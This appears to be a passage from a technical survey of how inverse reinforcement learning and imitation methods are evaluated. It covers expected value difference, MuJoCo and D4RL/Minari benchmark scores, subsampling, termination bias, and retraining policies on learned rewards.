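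Published EVD scores can be on different scales, even for the same method. *Deep Inverse Q-learning with Constraints* (Kalweit, Huegle and colleagues, 2020) reports an EVD of 11.58 for maximum-entropy IRL on a 32 × 32 Objectworld with 50 objects. *Stochastic Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ju, 2019) reports 48.9 for the same method on a 10 × 10 grid with 25 objects and γ = 0.9. With that discount factor and rewards between −1 and 1, every return lies between −10 and 10, so the EVD from any one starting state, or any average over starting states, is at most 20. Ju must have combined the states in some other way, perhaps by adding them up, so 48.9 is not on the same scale as 11.58. Ju's scores can still rank the four methods in that paper, where the best score was 11.3.

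Worlds that share a name can also differ. Jin and colleagues' Objectworld uses a different rule from the original, giving a reward of +1 within 1 step of a red dot and 3 steps of a blue one. *CWAE-IRL* (Kusari, 2019) uses Objectworld without EVD, comparing pictures of the learned rewards with a picture of the true one. Kusari criticizes rival methods for exaggerating the scale of the rewards, but this alone doesn't change the best policy.

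The amount of data can reverse the ranking of methods. Kalweit and colleagues' main method, inverse action-value iteration, calculates a reward directly from the expert's action probabilities. With 1.7 million recorded steps, it reached an EVD of 0.09 in under two minutes, while maximum-entropy IRL took about eight hours to reach 11.58. A version that learns from samples, without knowing the dynamics, reached 1.47. But 1.7 million steps is about 330 for each combination of cell and action, enough that copying the expert's action frequencies would also give an EVD close to zero. The result is therefore good evidence that the method is fast, but of little else. With 8 to 256 short demonstrations, a neural-network version of maximum-entropy IRL generalised better, and Kalweit and colleagues' methods overtook it only with more demonstrations.

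#### Ties and random policies

The definition of EVD assumes that the learned reward has one best policy. If a method gave routes A and B a reward of 1 each and C a reward of 0, the EVD would be 0 or 0.2 depending on how the planner broke the tie. If the learned reward were zero everywhere, the EVD could be anything from 0 to its largest possible value.

Experimenters also disagree about whether π̂ should be deterministic. Levine and colleagues always take the single best action, arguing that a randomised policy would be unfair to methods that don't use the maximum-entropy model. Kalweit and colleagues score randomised policies because their method assumes the expert's policy is randomised too.

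When the policy is randomised, the scale of the learned reward affects EVD. Suppose the commuter picks each route with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. Under the true rewards of 1, 0.8 and 0, the average true reward is about 0.76. A method that learned double these rewards would produce a less random policy, with an average true reward of about 0.85. Its EVD relative to the randomised true policy would be −0.09, so a harmless rescaling would appear to be better than the true reward. Rusu and colleagues report EVD for both kinds of policy, which seems the safest practice. Their preferred method did better than the others on both.

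### The horizon used during learning

Another choice is the discount factor that the IRL method uses. Xu and colleagues found that one smaller than the expert's often works better, because a larger discount factor lets the method fit more patterns of behaviour and so overfit a small set of demonstrations.

Their theorem bounds the loss in value, under the true reward and the true discount factor γ₀, when the method learns and plans with a smaller γ. The bound is the sum of two terms:

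(2R_max / (1 − γ)²) × √(log(|S||Π_γ| / 2δ) / 2N) + R_max (γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)).

Here N is the number of recorded state-action pairs, R_max is the largest possible reward, |S| is the number of states, |Π_γ| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The first term is the error from having little data. It grows with γ, partly because more policies can be optimal when the future matters more. The second term is the error from short-sighted planning, and it shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ₀.

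The bound is too loose to use for choosing γ. With γ₀ = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the second term alone is 90 times R_max, while the largest possible loss is 100 times R_max. The experiments are more persuasive. Xu and colleagues ran Ng and Russell's linear-programming method and maximum-entropy IRL in the two gridworlds and in two Objectworlds, one with a linear reward and one with a nonlinear reward. The true discount factor was 0.99 throughout, but the best one for learning was lower for both methods, in all four tasks and at every amount of data. When demonstrations were limited, errors generally fell to a minimum as γ rose, then climbed sharply.

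An experimenter can find a good discount factor without knowing the true reward. Xu and colleagues held back 20% of the recorded pairs, tried 20 discount factors, and kept the one whose policy made the fewest mistakes on the held-back pairs. This worked almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy, and consistently better than using 0.99.

These experiments use the number of states in which the policy picks a different action from the expert as a stand-in for the loss in value. As Arora and Doshi objected, one wrong action can matter more than many others, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about EVD. Still, the finding complicates the usual comparison, because if every method in a study learns with the true discount factor, some of the differences in EVD may reflect how badly each one overfits at that setting. Xu and colleagues also plan with the learned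 reward and the shorter horizon together, whereas the standard EVD procedure would plan with that reward at a discount factor of 0.99, which could give a quite different policy.

### Worlds too large to solve

Value iteration on a 32 × 32 grid tracks 1,024 states and five actions, which is trivial for a computer. A robot arm with continuous joint angles has no finite list of states, so the experimenter has to train a policy on the learned reward by RL and estimate its return from sample runs. A poor score could mean that the reward was wrong or that the training failed. Exact EVD avoids this ambiguity only because the world is small.

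The need for a true reward is just as restrictive. Besides testing their method on Objectworld, Rusu and colleagues fitted it to the paths of 26 visits to a ceramics gallery in Los Angeles. There was no true reward to score against, so the researchers measured how far simulated visitors strayed from the real paths.

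## Scores of the imitating policy on simulated control benchmarks

Most experimenters compare the in-loop policy's return under the true reward with the expert's when the environment is too large to solve exactly. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL this way in 2016, and it has been the most common test of IRL and adversarial imitation since. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) still uses this test, along with one of reward recovery, to evaluate a method meant to make IRL training more stable.

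### The robots, their rewards and the score

The standard tasks come from OpenAI Gym, a library of RL environments that the Farama Foundation now maintains as Gymnasium, and they run in the MuJoCo physics simulator. Many papers use the same five simulated robots, each of which has to move forward. The true reward increases with forward speed and decreases slightly with motor effort. Four of the robots also get a fixed bonus for every step on which they haven't fallen, and a fall ends the episode. The fifth, HalfCheetah, gets no such bonus, and its episodes always run to the limit of 1,000 steps.

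The usual score is the normalised return,

(policy's return − random return) / (expert's return − random return).

On HalfCheetah, Ho and Ermon's random policy earned a return of −282 and their expert earned 4,463. A policy cloned from 25 demonstrations earned 3,719, so its normalised score is (3,719 + 282)/(4,463 + 282), or 0.84. The table gives Ho and Ermon's returns for all five robots, with normalised scores for the smallest set of demonstrations they tried on each (80 for Humanoid and 4 for the others).

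| Task | Robot | Bonus per step | Random return | Expert return | Cloning | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | one leg | 1 | 14 | 3,571 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
| HalfCheetah | two legs, long body | none | −282 | 4,463 | −0.04 | 1.01 |
| Walker2d | two legs | 1 | 1 | 6,717 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Ant | four legs | 1 | −70 | 4,228 | 0.39 | 0.76 |
| Humanoid | two legs, two arms | 5 | 123 | 9,575 | 0.13 | 1.07 |

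GAIL looks far better than behavioural cloning (BC) here, but the scores are noisy. For these five robots, Ho and Ermon averaged each score over 50 episodes but apparently trained only one policy per setting. BC scored 0.89 on Walker2d with 11 demonstrations and 0.19 with 18. More data from the same expert shouldn't lower the score that much, so at least one of those numbers probably comes from a lucky or unlucky training run.

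The survival bonus also inflates some scores. A Humanoid that stays up for 1,000 steps gets 5,000 from the bonus alone. Two feature-matching methods in the same study scored between 5,093 and 5,412 on Humanoid, or 0.53 to 0.56 after normalisation. A robot would get about the same score for staying up and barely moving.

A score close to the expert's is less informative when the expert is weak. Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn, given one demonstration, reached 93% to 100% of the expert's return on all five robots. On Humanoid it earned 5,227, against 233 for GAIL. But the Humanoid expert earned only 5,313, so a policy that stood still would have come within about 6% of it, before subtracting the penalty for effort. Their table also leaves out behavioral cloning, which is an important omission.

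### Datasets borrowed from offline reinforcement learning

Training a new expert for each paper makes results hard to compare, so many IRL papers now take their demonstrations from public datasets. Researchers built most of these datasets for *offline* RL, in which an algorithm learns from recorded steps and their rewards without acting in the environment. An IRL experimenter removes the rewards, picks some trajectories as demonstrations, and may give the method the rest as unlabelled experience.

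The best-known collection is D4RL. Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020), in *D4RL*, provide several kinds of dataset for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d:

- "Random" data come from an untrained policy.
- "Medium" data come from a policy whose training they stopped early.
- "Medium-replay" data contain everything that policy experienced on its way to the medium level.
- "Medium-expert" data are an equal mix of expert and worse behaviour.

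The collection also covers harder tasks. In Adroit, a simulated hand with 24 joints hammers a nail, opens a door, twirls a pen or moves a ball, and the demonstrations come from both people and trained policies. In Franka Kitchen, a robot arm has to put a microwave, a kettle, a light and a cabinet into a requested configuration. In the maze tasks, a ball (Maze2D) or the four-legged Ant (AntMaze) has to reach a goal. Most of the recorded trajectories lead elsewhere, so the learner has to join pieces of different ones. AntMaze gives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and no other reward.

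D4RL scores are normalised returns multiplied by 100, but a score of 100 corresponds to different levels of performance in different tasks. For the walking robots, it matches the return of an agent trained by RL. In Maze2D, it matches the return of the hand-written controller that collected the data, and in AntMaze and Franka Kitchen, it matches an estimate of the highest possible score. An average across these domains is therefore hard to interpret.

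D4RL depends on old software that nobody maintains. *Minari* (Younis, Perez-Vicente et al., 2026) presents its successor, a library of 338 datasets, each stored with the environment settings, random seeds and software versions needed to regenerate it. The library includes D4RL's maze, Adroit and kitchen tasks, rebuilt on current software, and new datasets for the MuJoCo robots.

Scores from D4RL and Minari aren't interchangeable. Minari's HalfCheetah expert earns 1.34 times as much reward as D4RL's, and its Walker2d expert 1.49 times as much, so a policy that scores 100 in D4RL would score roughly 75 on Minari's scale for HalfCheetah and 67 for Walker2d. "Medium" also means something different in each collection. Cloning the medium HalfCheetah data scores about 42 in D4RL and 95 in Minari, even though Minari's expert is stronger. Some of the difference may arise because Minari reports the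 best checkpoint from each training run. For the kitchen datasets, Fu and colleagues (D4RL) say that "partial" contains complete solutions and "mixed" does not, while Younis and colleagues (Minari) say the opposite.

The tasks also change between versions, so the name "Ant" alone does not fully specify a test. Ho and Ermon's Ant policy received 111 numbers at each step. Version 4 leaves out the contact forces by default, which reduces this to 27, and version 5 puts most of them back, for a total of 105. Younis and colleagues warn that a different time limit or simulator version is enough to make scores incomparable.

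LocoMuJoCo, which Al-Hafez and colleagues released in 2023, is one of the few suites designed for imitation from the start. It has four-legged robots, humanoids and models of the human body with muscles, and its demonstrations include motion-capture recordings of people as well as synthetic experts. The recordings are more realistic, but the people in them had no known reward. The suite scores policies with hand-written measures for each task, and a good score on these is weaker evidence of reward recovery than a good score on Hopper.

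### Keeping one step in twenty

Ho and Ermon's demonstrations contained only about 50 state-action pairs each, although an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes the subsampling procedure, in which the experimenter picks a random step among the first 20 and keeps only that step and every twentieth one after it.

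In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) follow the same convention and explain that it is meant to make imitation harder. They note that behavioural cloning is competitive with GAIL when given full trajectories.

Missing steps in the demonstrations hurt cloning because of how these simulators work. *Rethinking ValueDice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2022) points out that the MuJoCo walking tasks are almost deterministic and always start in nearly the same position. A policy that has seen the expert's action at every step of one complete run can therefore repeat that run. It rarely reaches an unfamiliar state, so its errors have little chance to compound. A policy that has seen only one step in twenty has to guess the actions for the other nineteen. An adversarial method also has to guess, but it can practise in the simulator and find out whether its guesses lead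 back to the states it has seen.

The theory fits this account. For a world with |S| states, episodes of H steps and m demonstrations, the general bound on how far cloning's return falls below the expert's grows like |S|H²/m. With deterministic dynamics, the bound grows like |S|H/m, which is smaller by a factor of H, or 1,000 for 1,000-step episodes. The bounds explain the pattern on MuJoCo, but they are for finite worlds, so they don't predict actual scores there.

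Li and colleagues tested the point on ValueDICE, a method that matches the expert's distribution of states and actions and can learn from recordings alone. The paper that introduced ValueDICE, *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019), reported that behavioral cloning usually failed to match the expert when given one expert trajectory, while ValueDICE did well. With ten trajectories, cloning matched the expert too.

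Li and colleagues reran the comparison with one complete trajectory and found that cloning did well early in training and then got worse, a sign of overfitting. With weight decay, a standard penalty on large network weights, cloning nearly matched the expert and performed on a par with ValueDICE. ValueDICE already included a regulariser, and it did poorly when they removed it. Their cloned policy was also deterministic, whereas the original cloning baseline had learned how much to randomise its actions, which they found could hurt performance badly. Much of ValueDICE's published advantage therefore came from a poorly tuned baseline.

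They then gave ValueDICE ten trajectories with only every twentieth step and let it train in the simulator. It failed, while DAC, Kostrikov and colleagues' method, still worked. On complete trajectories, the original ValueDICE paper had ranked it level with or above DAC on nearly every task. A choice about data preparation, which papers often mention only briefly, was enough to reverse the ranking.

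Both full and subsampled data are acceptable, and the fair approach is to report results on both. Subsampling may be a reasonable stand-in for patchy recordings, and it tests whether a method can fill gaps. But a method that beats cloning on subsampled data has done so on a test that experimenters made harder in a way that particularly hurts cloning. Where full data are plentiful, other methods may have no room to improve on cloning. In Younis and colleagues' baselines, cloning scores between 102 and 108 on Minari's expert datasets for Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d.

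### Very simple rewards as a control

Comparing a method with cloning tests whether it needed a reward at all. To test whether it needed a sophisticated reward, the method can also be compared with simpler ones. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2025) compares several ways of rewarding an agent for being close to an expert's trajectory. Unlike the methods above, these compute the reward by a fixed rule, so they involve no in-loop policy.

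The simplest rule, Min-Dist, gives each state a reward equal to minus its distance from the nearest state in the demonstration. Seg-Match cuts the demonstration into as many consecutive segments as the agent's trajectory has steps, and compares each step only with the corresponding segment. The more elaborate rules use *optimal transport*, which pairs the states of two whole trajectories to minimize the total distance between paired states. Plain optimal transport ignores the order of the states, but a variant called TemporalOT pairs only states that occur at similar times.

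For the offline tests, Dong and colleagues took the highest-return trajectory in each D4RL dataset as the demonstration and replaced all the rewards in the dataset with ones computed by each rule. They then trained policies with two offline RL algorithms, IQL and ReBRAC. In a separate test on MetaWorld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, the agent started with two demonstrations and had to collect all its other experience itself. The table shows total D4RL scores over nine locomotion datasets and total success rates, in per cent, over nine MetaWorld tasks.

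| Reward used in training | Locomotion, IQL | Locomotion, ReBRAC | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 709 | 796 | 188 |
| Optimal transport | 662 | 752 | 392 |
| TemporalOT | 695 | 759 | 450 |
| Seg-Match | 709 | 759 | 440 (smoothed) |
| Min-Dist | 679 | 758 | 0 |

With IQL, Seg-Match did as well as the true reward and better than either form of optimal transport. With ReBRAC, the four rules were practically tied. Cloning scored 454 in total, but it isn't a fair control because it copied all the data in each set, good and bad, while the other methods used information about which trajectory was best. Cloning only the best tenth of the trajectories, as Younis and colleagues do in one of their baselines, would be fairer.

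These results show that policy scores are an unreliable measure of reward quality. On the medium Hopper data, IQL scored 63.5 with the true reward and 76.8 with Seg-Match. Seg-Match can't be more accurate than the true reward; it was just easier for IQL to learn from. A different algorithm, ReBRAC, scored 102 with the true reward on the same data. The problem is clearer in MetaWorld, where the true reward is given only for finishing the task, so an agent that never happens to succeed learns nothing from it.

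Min-Dist did fine offline but failed on every MetaWorld task. The starting position is a state in the demonstration, so an agent trained with Min-Dist can collect nearly the highest possible reward by staying put. The offline tests hid this flaw because the recordings already contained useful behaviour and offline algorithms are built to stay close to it.

### How a constant reward can teach a robot to stand

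In adversarial imitation, part of the policy's score may come from the formula that turns the discriminator's output into a reward, regardless of what the discriminator has learned. GAIL implementations commonly use −ln(1 − D) as the reward, where D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. Because D lies between 0 and 1, this reward is always positive, while another common choice, ln D, is always negative.

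Suppose the discriminator has learned nothing and outputs 0.5 for everything. The first formula then gives a reward of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, at every step, and 0 once the episode ends. With a discount factor of 0.99, a Hopper that falls after 50 steps gets a return of about 27, and one that stays up for 1,000 steps gets about 69. The agent therefore learns to stay up, which also increases its return under the true reward. The second formula gives a reward of about −0.69 at every step, so the return is about −27 for falling after 50 steps and −69 for staying up. The agent then does best by falling as soon as possible.

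Kostrikov and colleagues tested the positive reward formula on Hopper with the discriminator fixed at 0.5 and no demonstrations. The agent earned about 1,000, roughly a third of the expert's return, and beat behavioural cloning. A Hopper that stood still for a full episode would also collect 1,000 in survival bonuses, though the agent may have done something else.

This is *termination bias*, and it can hurt as well as help. If the task is to finish quickly, a positive reward gives the agent a reason to dawdle. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with three states, which could be the commuter's home, a junction and the office. The expert drives from home to the junction and then to the office. Another driver returns home once from the junction before going on to work. If the discriminator is as accurate as it can be at telling these two drivers apart, the rewards are:

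- home to junction: D = 1/2, reward 0.69
- junction to office: D = 2/3, reward 1.10
- junction back to home: D = 0, reward 0

With γ = 0.99, the expert's route has a return of 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78. The detour has a return of 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44. The discriminator correctly identifies the wrong turn and assigns it zero reward, but the detour still has the higher return because the driver receives the reward for the first stretch of road twice.

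On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a block as fast as possible, the agent also failed completely when trained with the positive reward and 600 complete human demonstrations. AIRL's reward, ln D − ln(1 − D), can be positive or negative and is 0 when D = 0.5, but it has a milder form of the same problem. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent's clumsy behaviour from the demonstrations, so most rewards are negative and the agent may learn to end episodes early.

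Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by adding an *absorbing state*, which the agent enters when the episode ends and never leaves. The discriminator assigns this state a reward like any other, so the end of an episode is no longer treated as worth zero. If D is 0.5 everywhere, the agent now receives 0.69 per step whether or not it falls, so it has no incentive to do either. With this change, their agent quickly learned the robot-arm task from the same kind of human data.

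A constant reward is a useful control whenever episodes can end early. HalfCheetah is also useful because its episodes have a fixed length, so a constant reward gives every policy the same return and no signal to learn from.

### What a near-expert score supports

A high score on these benchmarks is good evidence that the in-loop policy imitates the expert in that simulator, but weak evidence about the reward. For example, after a perfectly successful run of GAIL, the policy would score 1.0, but the discriminator would output 0.5 everywhere. A policy trained on that same constant reward scored about 1,000 on Hopper without any demonstrations.

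IRL methods such as AIRL and IQ-Learn are designed to recover a more informative reward than GAIL, and they may well succeed. But the score of the policy learned during IRL can't confirm this, because GAIL can get the same score without recovering such a reward.

Imitation is enough for the many users who only need a robot to do one job in one place. For them, an IRL method is worthwhile only if it improves on cloning enough to justify the extra simulation. Ho and Ermon's runs on Hopper used 25 million simulated steps, while cloning used none. If complete recordings are available and a well-regularised clone already matches the expert, these users have little reason to run an IRL method. Anyone who wants the reward itself will need a test that doesn't involve the policy trained in the IRL loop.

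## Training new policies from scratch on the learned reward

A retraining test evaluates a learned reward without relying on the policy trained alongside it. The experimenter freezes the reward, trains a new policy on it from random weights until the policy stops improving, and scores that policy by the true reward. The environment can be the original one or, in a transfer test, a changed one.

Subtracting the retrained policy's true return from the expert's gives an estimate of the expected value difference (EVD). The estimate is noisy because both the IRL run and the later RL run involve chance, so it helps to repeat both. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained five new policies on each of ten learned rewards for every setting they compared. They also rescaled the rewards during retraining. RL hyperparameters such as the learning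 rate suit rewards of a particular size, so without rescaling, a reward could fail merely because its values were 100 times too large.

### Why a reward can fail after its in-loop policy succeeds

Late in training, the in-loop policy behaves much like the expert, so most of the data used to update the reward come from places near the expert's route. The reward elsewhere can drift or stay wrong. A new policy starts by moving at random and spends its early training in those other places. If the reward is wrongly high in a car park across town, a new driver may settle there and never reach the office. McKinney and colleagues call such spurious high values *reward delusions*.

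The reward also keeps changing while the in-loop policy learns from it. Suppose the commuter takes the ring road on 75% of mornings and the bridge on 25%, while the in-loop policy currently takes them on 90% and 10%. With an ideal discriminator, the adversarial reward ln D − ln(1 − D) for each route is the logarithm of the commuter's frequency divided by the policy's. It is ln(0.75/0.9) = −0.18 for the ring road and ln(0.25/0.1) = 0.92 for the bridge. These values suit the in-loop policy, which should take the bridge a little more often, but a new policy trained on them as a fixed reward would take the bridge every day.

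If training continues until the frequencies match, both rewards become ln 1 = 0 and a new policy has nothing to learn from. To avoid this, Fu and colleagues designed AIRL's discriminator to treat the current policy's action probabilities as a separate, known term. The part they keep as the reward should then not become constant as the policy improves.

A reward can have the right optimal policy and still be very hard to learn from. With discounting, a reward of 1 for reaching the office and 0 for everything else makes the fastest route optimal, but a driver who turns at random may never arrive. Potential shaping can make such a reward easier to learn from without changing which policies are optimal. In the best case, the potential of each place is its value under the optimal policy. If moves are also deterministic, the shaped reward is zero for every optimal action and negative for every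 other one, so the driver only has to look one junction ahead.

IRL does not inherently favor rewards that are easy to train on. Sapora, Swamy and colleagues (2024) point out in *EvIL* that most methods adjust the reward according to the difference in return between the expert and the learner, which reward shaping does not change. Ng and Russell asked in 2000 whether IRL algorithms could recover such "easy" rewards.

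### Solving the inner problem fully or in small steps

Sapora and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to a shortcut that older methods avoid. Older methods, including maximum-entropy IRL and Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, find the best policy for each candidate reward before adjusting it, so each iteration is a kind of retraining test.

GAIL, AIRL and most later adversarial methods improve the policy only slightly between reward updates. This saves much simulation, but it means updating the reward without testing whether a policy could learn from it alone. Solving for the best policy after every update, as earlier methods did, might take an infeasible amount of simulation on large problems. It would also not fix poor shaping, because the theory behind those methods assumes that the learner can always find the best policy, however hard the reward is to optimise.

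### The maze and the disabled ant

Fu and colleagues introduced two transfer tests for AIRL that later papers have reused. In PointMaze, a ball must get round a wall to reach a goal, and the experimenter then moves the wall to block the old route. In the other test, the demonstrations come from a simulated four-legged ant, and the new policy must control an ant with two legs disabled and shrunk. Fu and colleagues reported that AIRL's reward worked almost as well as the true one in the changed maze when the learned reward depended only on the state. Rewards that also depended on the action did not transfer.

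Gleave and colleagues repeated the maze test and got a very different result. The table shows returns under the true reward, where values closer to zero are better. The retrained returns are averages over nine training runs.

| Reward | In-loop policy | Retrained, same maze | Retrained, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | – | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| AIRL, state only | −5.43 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
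| AIRL, state and action | −5.05 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Preference comparisons | – | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Regression on true rewards | – | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Mirage | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Both of AIRL's in-loop policies did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, so AIRL would have appeared to work by the usual benchmark score. New policies trained on the same rewards did very badly, even in the original maze. They scored about as badly as policies trained on Mirage, a reward that Gleave and colleagues built by hand to match the true one everywhere except at one distant spot, where the reward is higher than at the goal.

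Gleave and colleagues suggest that AIRL's rewards were reasonable for the moves its in-loop policy made but not for the different moves a new policy tries. It isn't clear why Fu and colleagues had more success with the state-only version. Implementation details may matter, but AIRL does not reliably produce rewards that transfer in this maze.

Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, had much better results with a method that uses its discriminator differently. f-IRL compares how often the expert and the policy visit each state, then uses the ratio to adjust a separate reward network. In the ring-road example, −0.18 and 0.92 would adjust the existing reward instead of replacing it. Ni and colleagues then trained new policies with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard RL algorithm. The table gives returns with one demonstration, as a share of the expert's. The f-IRL rows average three versions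 of the method, each of which measures the mismatch in visits differently.

| Method and policy | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL, in-loop | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, retrained | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL, in-loop | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| f-IRL, retrained | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

Retraining barely reduced performance here, and on Ant the new policies did better than the in-loop ones. So a large drop after retraining is not inevitable, even with neural-network rewards. AIRL's retrained policy earned −0.03 times the expert's return on HalfCheetah, but its in-loop policy had earned only 0.19. Ni and colleagues could not get AIRL to work even before retraining, despite heavy tuning, so this result is little evidence about the effect of retraining.

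On the disabled ant, a policy trained on f-IRL's reward earned 141.1, against 145.5 for maximum-entropy IRL and 130.3 for AIRL. (The AIRL figure probably comes from Fu and colleagues' experiment, since AIRL failed on the ordinary ant in Ni and colleagues' experiment.) A GAIL policy transferred directly to the disabled ant earned −29.9, so retraining on a learned reward was clearly better than reusing a policy. But a policy trained on the true reward earned 315.5, more than twice as much as any of them. Ni and colleagues call f-IRL's reward robust, which seems generous given that the policy trained on it earned 45% as much as the one trained on the true reward.

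### When more in-loop training gives a worse reward

McKinney and colleagues found that in-loop and retrained performance can move in opposite directions. They studied preference-based reward learning, which is related to IRL but learns from comparisons instead of demonstrations. The in-loop policy produces short clips of behaviour, a labeller picks the better clip in each pair, and a network learns a reward that explains those choices. In these experiments, the labeller was a program that used the true reward and sometimes made mistakes.

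On HalfCheetah, every run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips, but the in-loop policy trained for different numbers of steps, up to 8 million. Longer training raised the in-loop policy's true return but lowered that of the retrained policies. Choosing among these runs by the in-loop policy's true return would therefore have selected the rewards that were worst for training a new policy.

The clips used to train the reward network probably explain the reversal. In an example run with 8 million steps, most of the clips showed the robot already running well, so the network had few examples of the transition from poor to good running, which a new policy has to learn. In a run with 1 million steps, the clips covered good and bad running more evenly. McKinney and colleagues offer this explanation as a hypothesis. They did not see the same reversal in a 10 × 10 gridworld, where extra practice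 left retrained performance roughly unchanged.

The same thing could happen in adversarial IRL, which also updates its reward with data from an in-loop policy that keeps improving, but this experiment doesn't show that it does. Preference-based rewards also don't always retrain badly. The one in PointMaze came close to the true reward in the original maze.

A second gridworld shows how delusions arise. It has two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inner room. The in-loop policies mostly stayed there, so the reward network had little data about the outer room. With a single reward network, some retrained policies did much better than their in-loop policies, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. McKinney and colleagues then averaged the rewards from five networks, each trained on a different sample of the data. Every retrained policy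 then did at least as well as its in-loop policy, while the in-loop policies' performance barely changed. Separate networks tend to make different errors where they have no data, so averaging reduces falsely high rewards.

### EvIL's repairs

Sapora and colleagues tried to fix these failures in adversarial IRL. They trained experts on Hopper, Walker, Ant and Humanoid and gave each learner 100 complete demonstrations, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain any failure. Their baseline was based on GAIL, with standard additions to stabilise training and a discriminator that took only states as input.

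Retraining on the baseline's final reward went badly. On Ant, the new policies ended with a negative true return. On the other three robots, they improved for a while and then levelled off well below the expert, apparently stuck. Sapora and colleagues made three main changes, and call the result IRL++:

- A *policy buffer* stores behaviour from every earlier in-loop policy, and the discriminator keeps training on all of it. This makes it less likely to forget that clumsy early behaviour was wrong.
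- An *ensemble* of five discriminators, each trained on data from a different in-loop policy, supplies the average of their rewards. Together they cover more of the places a new policy might visit.
- *Random resets* occasionally replace an in-loop policy with a new, untrained one. Resets are frequent at first and become rarer.

The resets restore some of the older methods' protection, because the reward repeatedly has to train a policy from scratch. They also seem to matter most. In an ablation, Sapora and colleagues measured the correlation between the learned and true rewards on states that the learner visited. With five in-loop policies, the correlation was 0.14 for the baseline, 0.43 with the buffer added and 0.63 with resets added. The full method reached 0.67, and removing only the resets cut this to 0.25. A larger reward network lowered the correlation, so the baseline's poor result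 was probably not due to a small network. These correlations don't measure retrained returns, but new policies trained on IRL++ rewards also did much better than those trained on the baseline's rewards.

Learning was still slow on Walker and Ant, so the complete method, EvIL, adds a shaping term. It starts with 64 random variations of a potential function. For each one, it trains a new policy on the shaped reward and records how quickly the policy's performance on the learned reward improves. It then moves the potential towards the variations that led to faster learning, and repeats the process for 300 generations. This takes 19,200 training runs for one reward, although most cover only the first part of training. Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that this makes sense only where simulation takes few resources and the final training takes many, for example on a physical robot.

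With the evolved shaping, retrained policies matched or exceeded the expert on Hopper and Humanoid, and on Ant they scored thousands of points above the baseline. Another option was to use the value function from the expert's training as the potential, though ordinary users would not have that function. This helped on Ant but slowed learning on the other three robots. The expert's value function is probably accurate only in states that a good policy visits, and an untrained policy needs guidance in other states.

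Sapora and colleagues also ran two transfer tests, using only the original environment for IRL. In one, the simulator replaced 5% of the policy's actions with random ones. In the other, they sampled ten altered bodies for each robot, with different limb sizes and joint ranges. For example, the length of Hopper's foot varied by up to 10% in either direction. EvIL did best in both tests, followed by IRL++ and then behavioural cloning (BC). BC's performance fell furthest on the altered bodies. The comparison with BC favours the IRL methods, since their policies train in the changed environment and the cloned policy does not. Comparing EvIL with IRL++ is fairer and suggests that the shaping remains useful after modest changes.

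### Retraining in newer methods

BC-IRL, which Szot and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds a version of the retraining criterion into the learning objective. It updates a policy with the current reward, then adjusts the reward so that the updated policy's actions come closer to the expert's. Chen and colleagues note that it measures closeness by the mean squared error between actions. Szot and colleagues argue that maximum-entropy methods raise the reward around the demonstrations and leave it uninformative elsewhere. In their hardest tests on new situations, BC-IRL succeeded more than twice as often as the baselines.

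PIRO, Chen and colleagues' method, limits how far the reward can move in each update. To test transfer, they learned a reward in still air on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, then trained a policy on that reward with random wind. Their evidence is pictures of individual landings, most of which succeed. This is encouraging but much weaker than a table of returns, because the pictures don't show how much return was lost or whether training on the true reward would have prevented the failures.

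*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removes the in-loop policy. Its method, LFIRL, first trains a diffusion policy, a model that turns random noise into expert-like actions in small steps. LFIRL estimates Q-values from those steps, which indicate how the expert's preference changes as an action changes slightly. Comparing actions in one state can't show how good that state is relative to others, so a further stage estimates an offset for each state. The last stage calculates the reward. Because LFIRL has no in-loop policy to score, the natural test is to train a new policy on the learned reward.

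With 2,000 demonstrations, new SAC policies trained on LFIRL's rewards succeeded in 98% of attempts in a small maze, 39% in a medium one and 31% in a large one. Halving the margin by which the expert's action has to beat nearby actions reduced success in the small maze to 57%, and doubling it reduced success to 61%. On three walking and swimming robots, policies trained with the standard version of LFIRL earned between 83% and 90% of the expert's return. For two harder tasks, handling a pen with a robot hand and pushing a T-shaped block, the researchers only checked whether the reward could distinguish good trajectories from bad ones, without training new policies. This is an easier test because no policy is being trained to maximize the reward, which could lead it to exploit the reward's errors.

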